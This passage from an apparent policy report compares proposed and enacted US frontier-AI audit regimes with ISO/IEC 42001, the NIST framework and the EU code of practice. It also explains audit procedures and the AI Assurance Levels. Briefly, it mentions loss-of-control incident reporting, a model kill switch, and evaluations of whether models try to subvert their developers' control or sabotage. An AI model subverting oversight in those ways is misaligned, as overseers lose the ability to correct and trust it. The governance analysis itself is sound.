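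Legislators also dropped a commission that would have written standards for these auditors. A California State Assembly committee document describes an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. It would have published minimum standards, based on the state's legal requirements, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded them. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, contains no commission, although the site's summary still describes one. The act relies instead on the Government Operations Agency's working groups, whose members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California could therefore approve auditors before it settles the standards they should audit against.

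On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing both acts, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for IVO criteria up to May 2027. He also told the agency to open the auditor registry in 2027 instead of by January 2029. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date for the registry. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so auditors will have at least a year to register voluntarily.

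The order also asks for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on measures that go well beyond the two acts. The agency, working with national experts, must consider:

- placing IVO staff inside frontier developers' offices;
- having IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- wider incident reporting, to cover events in which a developer loses control of a model.

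Making developers accept IVO staff or checks would presumably require a new statute, because SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

A developer that already pays for an Illinois audit might be able to reuse some of it under SB 813, which directs the agency to avoid duplication where practicable by accepting audit reports that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq cautions that the requirements are not automatically equivalent and that someone would have to compare them.

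### New York

Gounardes's bill would restore to the RAISE Act an annual outside check like the one that legislators removed before it became law. A large developer would hire a "third party verifier" to report on four matters:

1. whether the developer complied with its framework, and each instance in which it did not;
2. where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance;
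3. whether the developer's redactions in published documents were lawful;
4. whether anything the developer told the public or the government about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance is inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

The second item addresses a weakness of auditing developers against documents they wrote themselves. If Dunmore's framework promised only to "take cyber risk seriously", an Illinois auditor could find no deviation from it, but the New York verifier would have to point out that the promise was too vague to check. This still falls short of an adequacy assessment, because a precise framework can be weak.

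The fourth item requires the verifier to compare the developer's statements with its records. If Dunmore told a legislative committee that it tests every model for cyberattack skills before release, and the verifier found one that was released untested, the verifier would report the inconsistency. An Illinois auditor should in principle catch the same statement, because the ban on false statements is part of section 10. But that auditor has to decide whether the statement was materially false or misleading, and whether Dunmore made it reasonably and in good faith. The New York verifier only has to notice that the statement conflicts with the findings, and can leave those legal questions to the attorney general.

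The New York State Senate bill would also have the verifier, rather than the developer, write and publish the summary within 60 days of completing the report. The developer would then have 15 days to link to it from its website. The full report would be exempt from public records requests, although the state could inspect an unredacted copy. The public would therefore see less of the report than in Illinois, where a redacted version goes online.

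Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier, provided neither has a financial stake in the other. The state office that administers the RAISE Act would have until 1 July 2028 to write rules for accrediting verifiers. These rules would require expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and would set how much access developers must give verifiers. From 1 January 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers. The office would review its rules every year to keep up with the science and with the market for verifiers.

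### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for computing power as the states but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. The spending and revenue figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Category | Gross revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
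| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must pass both thresholds to enter a category. A young company that had spent $1.2 billion on training and earned $60 million in three years would be large under the federal bill, but too small for the Illinois audit. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI over three years would be large enough for the Illinois audit, but not large under the federal bill. The spending test seems better at identifying companies that can build dangerous models, since a developer can train one before it has many customers. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

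### The two federal examinations

Large developers would need a compliance audit within a year of the federal bill becoming law, or within 90 days of qualifying as large developers if that is later, and then every year. The wording closely follows the Illinois act, including its list of report contents, with two important differences. The federal auditor would check compliance only with the developer's framework, so it would not have to examine the developer's transparency reports or public statements. It would also have a right to timely access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

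The bill would also limit developers' freedom to write their own duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. If those requirements were strict, a compliance audit against a framework would mean considerably more than it does under state law.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill covers both the models developers release and those they use only internally. No enacted American law requires this kind of adequacy assessment.

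The IVO judges whether safeguards are sufficient by the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

This is a looser test than Hand's inequality in negligence law, which considers one precaution at a time. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The model passes the federal test. If a $100 million safeguard would halve the probability of the disaster, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion, fifty times its cost. Omitting it would be careless under Hand's inequality, but the model would still pass the federal test without it. As written, the federal definition would let a very useful model carry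 a lot of avoidable risk, though regulators could narrow this gap because the bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments.

The benefits are also hard to estimate. An IVO would have to put a value on future medical research or economic growth from a model, and its conclusion could depend more on that estimate than on its tests of the safeguards.

### Licensing the federal assessors

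An organisation applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could advise on these decisions.

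The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model that the IVO had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to apply. The Under Secretary would also revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

Few organisations may be able to meet these conditions. The bill therefore starts the duty to hire an IVO one year after the government first licenses one with capacity to accept the work, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. Illinois instead fixes a date and requires no licence, so its audits will begin on time, but perhaps with less capable auditors. The federal bill would also require the Government Accountability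 Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

### From a critical report to corrective action

An IVO would decide how often to report according to the risk, with a maximum interval of six months. Each regular report would start a fixed sequence:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It lists any failures or weaknesses and recommends corrective actions.
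2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether these actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. By then it must also have published a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

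The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot delay telling the Under Secretary about bad findings. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can also see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. If the developer redacts a compliance audit report before publishing it, it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted one. The public would learn what the IVO recommended, but the developer would not have to publish the IVO's later opinion on the developer's response.

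The sequence does not oblige the developer to adopt the recommendations. The developer must describe its actions on time, and a missed deadline can bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the listed violations do not include rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations, which under the bill must cover the circumstances "mandating corrective action", would largely determine whether an unfavourable assessment forced a developer to change anything.

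A faster procedure applies when circumstances change between reports. The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid because of new information, emerging capabilities or a material change to the model. It must do the same if its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the Under Secretary after the last report has become inaccurate or misleading. The developer has seven days to reply to the IVO, which then has seven more to give its opinion. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the supplemental report.

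This procedure might have helped in the Dunmore case. If Dunmore were very large and its IVO had reported in March, the June retraining could have prompted a supplemental report that same month, whereas the Illinois auditor would not look at it until the following March. But the seven days start when the IVO makes its determination, and the bill sets no deadline for making one, so an IVO that spent all summer studying the retrained model would not have broken the rule by September. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment sooner, after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to the model.

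Under the bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days, which the Secretary can renew after making a new finding. Disobeying an order can bring a penalty of up to $10 million per day. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

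### What would happen to the state audits

Section 9 of the U.S. House bill would override much of the state legislation. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the Illinois act requires, including the audit, and would cover S10373 if New York passed it.

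A state could argue that a duty in force before the federal law is not "new", but the ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, suggests that the drafters meant to cover existing statutes. The two Californian acts on auditors would be more likely to survive, because AB 1405 places its duties on auditors and SB 813 imposes none on developers.

If the override worked, developers that are large but not very large would face a narrower examination than Illinois now requires, because the federal compliance audit doesn't cover transparency reports or public statements. Very large developers would face a much more thorough examination than Illinois requires. State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties.

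The bill gives developers no defence, presumption or safe harbour for passing either examination, although it would protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits. It also preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. Negligence law appears to fit that description, so the families in the Dunmore case could still sue. The court would then decide how much weight to give a favourable IVO report as evidence.

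## Which standards a frontier developer could be certified against

Passing an audit can establish that a developer took enough care only if the audit's standard requires that much care. The American laws and bills do not name a published standard that does, so an auditor would have to take one from elsewhere, use the developer's own framework, or judge the remaining risk directly, as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act.

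The candidates fall into three kinds:

- A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. Dunmore would pass if it had, for example, a written procedure for assessing cyber risk, staff responsible for it, and records showing that they follow it.
- A technical standard defines a test and a passing result. It might require that Dunmore's model, with its safeguards on, complete no more than two of a hundred specified hacking tasks.
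- An outcome standard limits the risk that remains. Dunmore would pass only if the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe were low enough, whatever procedures and tests it had used.

Outcome standards come closest to what the public wants to know, but they are hard to audit because nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that has not happened. Management-system standards are the easiest to audit because they cover documented procedures, and an auditor can read Dunmore's in an afternoon.

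### ISO/IEC 42001

Several leading developers already hold certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, so a bank with a customer-service chatbot and a company that trains frontier models can hold the same certificate. An organisation must:

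- define which of its activities the AI management system covers;
- adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
- assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and assess the systems' effects on people;
- provide competent staff, resources and records;
- monitor the results, audit itself and have senior managers review the findings;
- correct failures and keep improving.

The standard also lists 38 controls, such as documenting how the organisation tests its systems. Hyperproof, a compliance software company, says an organisation uses its risk assessment to write a "statement of applicability" recording which controls apply to it, which do not, and why.

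*Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) leaves most of the substance to each organisation. Its introduction, unchanged from the original standard, states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Organisations set their own AI objectives, and their managers approve the risks that remain after treatment. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If Dunmore plans to test each new model on twenty hacking tasks and does so, its testing is effective in this sense, even if a careful developer would have used two hundred.

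Google Cloud, which is certified, tells customers on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", although its checklist helps Google manage risk. Because the standard has to suit every user of AI, it could hardly set a danger threshold for models that only a few companies can build.

Certification bodies audit organisations against the standard, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online guide, dates ISO/IEC 42006 to 2025 and argues that it made certification credible in the second half of that year. Anthropic and Microsoft already had certificates by March 2025, so their first auditors worked under more general rules for certifying management systems.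 ISO/IEC 42006 may make auditors more consistent, but it adds no safety requirements for developers.

### Which developers hold a certificate

A certificate applies only to the activities within its stated scope. The standard lets an organisation cover just part of its business, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. The scopes that leading developers describe vary considerably:

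- Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued it. The announcement by Anthropic (2025) gives no scope, but a support article from Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface.
- Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
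- Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat service. Microsoft (2025) named the certifier as Mastermind, and Microsoft reports regular outside audits of both products.
- OpenAI has the broadest description. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* displays a certification badge and describes a management system covering the company's "consumer and business AI products and models", in its roles as both producer and provider.

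Most of these descriptions name products that customers buy. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office tool built on large language models, so a certificate for it need not cover the training of those models. Frontier AI laws also concern models that a developer uses only internally, and even OpenAI's description does not make clear whether its certificate covers them.

Customers cannot always see these limits easily. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry group's public register, lists the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without stating its scope. Anthropic's announcement described the certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework for managing risk, including "rigorous testing and monitoring". The certificate is good evidence that Anthropic has a process for testing, but much weaker evidence that the testing is rigorous,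 because the standard lets the company decide how much to test and how difficult the tests are.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups activities under four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out the context and possible harms), Measure (test and track the risks) and Manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). A 2024 profile for generative AI suggests about 200 actions on twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Neither document sets a maximum level of risk for developers.

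A table from NIST matches activities in its AI Risk Management Framework to clauses in a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One activity is to have procedures for deciding how much risk management is needed "based on the organization's risk tolerance", which NIST pairs with the ISO clauses on assessing and treating risk. A developer could therefore follow both documents and still have a high tolerance for risk.

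NIST does not certify anyone against its framework, though consultants offer assessments. Coalfire, a security assessment firm, assessed Google Cloud's AI work against both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and called it "mature", which is a professional opinion not based on an official pass mark. Texas courts may also lack a pass mark if a company claims the state's defence for internal reviews that "substantially" comply with NIST's generative AI profile, since the profile consists of suggestions.

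### Europe's drafts and its code of practice

European standards bodies are writing their own quality-management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286, and released a draft for public comment in October 2025. The standard supports Article 17 of the act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. A provider would have less freedom than under ISO/IEC 42001, because its procedures must achieve compliance with the act and protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not just meet the company's own objectives.

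Other drafts cover risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission originally wanted the whole set by April 2025, but the drafters missed that date. None of these standards can give providers the presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it in the *Official Journal*. The same condition applies to the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023), which the standards body CEN approved without changes in March 2026.

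Even when finished, these standards would not help much with catastrophic risk from frontier models, because their drafters have written them for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant. Independent experts drafted it and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments for developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs must, among other things:

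- write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date;
- assess at least four risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation;
- define levels of risk in terms of measurable model capabilities, and explain which levels it will accept;
- test its models, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities;
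- use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions;
- send the AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents.

The code is mainly a management-system standard, but it contains much more about catastrophic risk than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A developer could not leave cyberattacks off its list of risks, and would break its commitment if it ran only a fixed set of familiar tests. The developer still proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, but must justify it to the AI Office. The code has no certification scheme. Companies that sign it promise to follow it, and the AI Office monitors whether they do.

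None of these documents is a technical standard with a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. Drafting one would require tests that reliably measure those capabilities, and existing tests have serious limits.

### When developers write their own criteria

The Illinois auditor will check each developer against the act and the developer's own framework, so a less careful developer can get a better report than a stricter competitor.

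| | Dunmore | Ashby |
|---|---|---|
| Promised tests | 20 hacking tasks | 200 hacking tasks, plus a month of attacks by outside experts |
| Promised threshold for extra safeguards | 15 tasks completed (75%) | 20 tasks completed (10%) |
| What it did | Ran all 20 tasks before release | Ran all 200 tasks, but released the model a week before the experts finished |
| Likely audit finding | Substantial compliance | A material deviation |

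Ashby tested far more thoroughly than Dunmore and would have added safeguards at a much lower level of capability. But Ashby's report contains a deviation that the attorney general could treat as a violation, while Dunmore's contains none. Ashby's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less next year, which it could do without testing any less. Having promised less, it could later cut the outside experts to save money without breaking its framework.

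*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also criticises the state laws for requiring frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate. ARI adds that under self-regulation developers can revise their commitments whenever they like. A developer may be able to remove an inconvenient promise before the next audit, provided it publishes its reasons.

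Publication gives developers some reason to promise more. Customers and journalists can compare Dunmore's framework with Ashby's, and a family suing Dunmore could cite Ashby's stricter tests as evidence of what a careful developer does. But most readers cannot judge whether twenty hacking tasks are enough, and may see only that Dunmore passed its audit and Ashby had a deviation.

Voluntary commitments can produce reports that are equally hard to compare. The accord that the White House and leading AI companies announced in September 2026 calls for outside assessments of safety controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct them or what independence means. She warned that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs the company that certified Anthropic and sells such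 assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her objection is sound.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, could reduce the problem through the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set for frameworks. These must address each topic that a framework has to cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties and the security of model weights. The Under Secretary could do this by setting actual thresholds, or by little more than repeating the list of topics. A framework must also cover how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches to reducing risk. A developer could respond by citing ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, both of which let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

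### Would two auditors agree on acceptable risk?

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment uses an outcome standard, under which a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A weak framework would not help Dunmore pass, because the IVO judges the risk itself.

In the simplified case of one possible disaster, the model passes if *G* > *P* × *L*, where *G* is the expected benefit, *P* the probability of the disaster and *L* the loss if it happens. *P* must therefore be below *G* / *L*. In the earlier example, with an expected benefit of $50 billion and a possible loss of $1 trillion, that limit is 5%.

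Suppose two competent IVOs test the same model and get identical results. Both estimate the probability of disaster at 1%, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion. The first passes the model because it counts everything customers will gain from using it, which it values at $50 billion. The second fails the model because it counts only the $8 billion in gains that customers couldn't get from existing models. The bill does not define "anticipated benefits", so it does not settle which IVO is right.

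The IVOs could also disagree about the probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past cases, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. If a third IVO thought the probability was 6%, it would fail the model even if the benefits were $50 billion. The IVOs would also have to decide how to compare deaths with economic gains, and whether it matters that the people who benefit are often not the people at risk.

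So two competent auditors could easily reach opposite verdicts, especially on a model near the limit. They would probably agree on an extreme case, such as a model that gave detailed help with a biological weapon and had almost no safeguards, because even the highest plausible estimate of its benefits might not outweigh the risk.

The bill gives the Under Secretary some ways to narrow the disagreement. The minimum requirements for assessments could specify how to count benefits and which range of probabilities to use. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would at least expose a disagreement. But each instruction that makes verdicts more consistent also replaces part of the IVO's judgement with a rule, and the quality of the verdicts then depends on that rule.

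### A valid certificate and an untested danger

Suppose Dunmore holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers all its products and models, and its procedure calls for a risk assessment of every new model. When its staff assess a new one, they run the biology and hacking tests on their list, record the results and send them to senior managers, who approve the release. The new model can also find flaws in the software that controls water-treatment plants, but nobody tests for this because no earlier model could do it and it is not on the list.

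The certification body returns for a routine audit and examines the October file, which contains a risk assessment, test results and an approval from the right people. The standard requires a process for identifying and treating risks, but does not require that process to find every risk. Dunmore has released a dangerous model, but its certificate remains true because it has the required process and followed it.

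A demanding auditor might object that staff who only work through a fixed list are not really looking for risks, but Dunmore would normally keep its certificate while it improved the procedure. If Dunmore had skipped the assessment, the auditor would have a clearer failure to record. If someone at Dunmore discovered the capability and did nothing, that would also break the standard, which requires organisations to correct problems, so Dunmore is least likely to lose its certificate if nobody knows about the danger.

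EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified the quality-management system of Google's cloud business under the older ISO 9001 standard. In the small print, the certifier says its assessment relies on samples and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". It also says the certificate gives no immunity from legal obligations. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between, and Dunmore could release many models in that time.

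Other standards would treat the October release differently.

| Criterion | Does Dunmore still meet it after releasing the model? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if it followed an adequate procedure |
| NIST framework | Probably, though there is no official pass mark |
| Dunmore's own framework | Yes, unless it promised to test for this capability |
| EU code of practice | No, if it did no open-ended testing. Possibly yes, if it did such testing properly and missed the capability |
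| FRONTIER Act outcome standard | No, if the model's risk now outweighs its benefits |

Only the outcome standard makes the result depend on how dangerous the model is. But an IVO that did not know about a dangerous capability would wrongly pass the model. Auditors are more likely to be mistaken under an outcome standard than under a management-system standard, although a correct conclusion under a management-system standard can still leave the public unprotected.

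### Can process standards be made strict enough?

Supporters of process standards can reply that no standard prevents every accident, but that companies with good procedures have fewer. Some evidence from other industries supports this. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, although the total cost of injuries did not. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones.

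These studies suggest that process standards can bring modest improvements. But companies choose whether to seek certification, so better-run companies may be more likely to have it, and researchers can only partly adjust for this. Injuries and pollution also occur every year, so managers can see whether a new procedure works, while a frontier developer may get no such feedback before the catastrophe its procedures are supposed to prevent. ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for much comparable evidence to exist.

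Regulators can add specific requirements to a process standard, which is the more promising part of the reply. Brundage and colleagues list high-quality standards among the most urgent needs in frontier AI auditing and warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" without them. They want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria, and to conduct extra reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. Desai points to a new service that pairs a conventional examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests and quarterly retesting. With quarterly retesting, Dunmore's retrained model would have to pass a new test within three months, although the test might not cover the dangerous capability.

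ARI goes further and would have a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for frameworks. Every framework would have to cover five areas:

1. chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
2. cyberattacks;
3. the automation of AI research;
4. harmful manipulation;
5. autonomy, including loss of control.

For each area, the developer would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient, and state thresholds in terms of test results or model behaviour. The regulator would update the minimum regularly, drawing on developers' own practices, government analysis, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. It could relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it, but could not reduce the margin of safety.

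This would remove much of Dunmore's advantage over Ashby, because a developer could no longer pass with a threshold below the minimum. ARI also says that existing industry practice should inform the minimum without limiting it, much as Judge Hand refused to let tug owners set their own standard of care. Private auditors could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the frameworks are adequate. An auditor comparing Dunmore's framework with a published minimum would have a much more clearly defined task than an IVO weighing benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

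The regulator would still have to choose the right thresholds and revise them before new models made them out of date. ARI accepts that fixed standards will sometimes miss a new danger, so its proposal would require examiners to report any imminent risk of severe harm immediately, even if no standard covers it, and would let the government temporarily halt a model's development or use. In the water-treatment case, this would help only if an examiner noticed the capability that Dunmore's own staff had missed.

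## What an outside auditor can find out

A strict standard protects the public only if an auditor can tell whether a developer meets it. Suppose a regulator has set a demanding minimum standard for cyberattack testing, and Dunmore's framework promises to follow it. Dunmore's managers know which models they trained, which tests they ran and which results worried their staff. An auditor starts with only what Dunmore has published and has to learn the rest mostly from Dunmore.

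How much an auditor learns depends on the terms it agrees with the developer at the start. Developers usually keep these terms confidential, but OpenAI and its partners disclosed many of theirs in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would assess the company's models from the inside. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so these are not compliance audits. But a compliance auditor would have to negotiate most of the same points.

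### From scope to signed opinion

An audit starts with its scope, meaning the models, activities and period the auditor will examine and the criteria they will apply. Even when a statute sets the criteria, the auditor may not know about every model the developer has. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-known product and treats it as typical, while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can choose what to look for within that run. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

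The auditor then asks for documents, such as test plans, raw results, incident records and minutes of release decisions. State law may entitle the auditor to whatever is reasonably necessary, but an auditor can't easily request a document without knowing it exists. If a developer refuses a request without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI offers its assessors as needed, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training.

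Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out, such as a test that staff abandoned when the early results looked bad. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen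 these relationships over time.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an engineer who followed the dispute might tell an auditor less in an interview.

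An auditor cannot read everything, so they next examine a sample. Suppose Dunmore has 400 test records from last year and the auditor picks 40 at random. If staff skipped a required step in 40 of the 400 tests, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If Dunmore altered only four records, to hide a failed test, the chance falls to about one in three. The auditor would have to read about 210 records to raise it to 95%. Sampling is therefore much better at finding sloppy habits than a single concealed failure. It also works only if the list of records, which Dunmore supplies, is complete.

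The auditor can also test the models directly by repeating some of the developer's tests and adding new ones. Dunmore controls which versions the auditor can use, how many queries it can send, and whether it can switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do without them. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations, and grey-box access falls in between. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

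After the fieldwork, the auditor drafts its findings, and the developer checks them for factual errors and may ask to remove confidential material. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact parts of its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

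Management then responds to the findings, normally by saying which it accepts and what it will change. Dunmore might fix a problem before the auditor finishes the report, which is good for safety, but the report should still record the lapse. Otherwise, a certificate for the whole of last year would cover months in which Dunmore was breaking its framework.

Finally, the lead auditor signs an opinion. In financial auditing, an auditor can state reservations, conclude that the company failed the audit, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Managers normally sign a letter beforehand confirming that they have disclosed everything relevant. If the auditor had little chance to check that letter, the opinion depends heavily on the managers' honesty.

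### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit relies on the developer's own claims. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks | Black-box queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a small amount of internal information | There were no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
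| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, and interviews across departments | The developer ran the tests it described and followed its release procedure, in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | There were no undisclosed major training runs, and the developer's claims are very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves collusion |
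| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The developer complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion and compromised hardware |

The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, so price alone is a weak reason to stay at the lowest level.

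AAL-1 is not enough for Dunmore's certificate. The auditor could compare the framework with the act, but would largely have to take Dunmore's word that it had kept its promises. AAL-2 is the lowest level that could support a conclusion about what Dunmore did. Even at AAL-2, an auditor who assumed that Dunmore was basically honest would probably miss a failed test that Dunmore had carefully hidden. An auditor would need AAL-3 to have a good chance of finding it.

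According to the January 2026 paper, METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was among the first audits to reach AAL-1, then the highest level in practice. In its forecast, AAL-2 could become achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

OpenAI's agreements in November went partway towards AAL-2. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and OpenAI has promised Apollo training data, monitoring records and contact with researchers. But Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's wider practices, including security and how managers decide to release a model.

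### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

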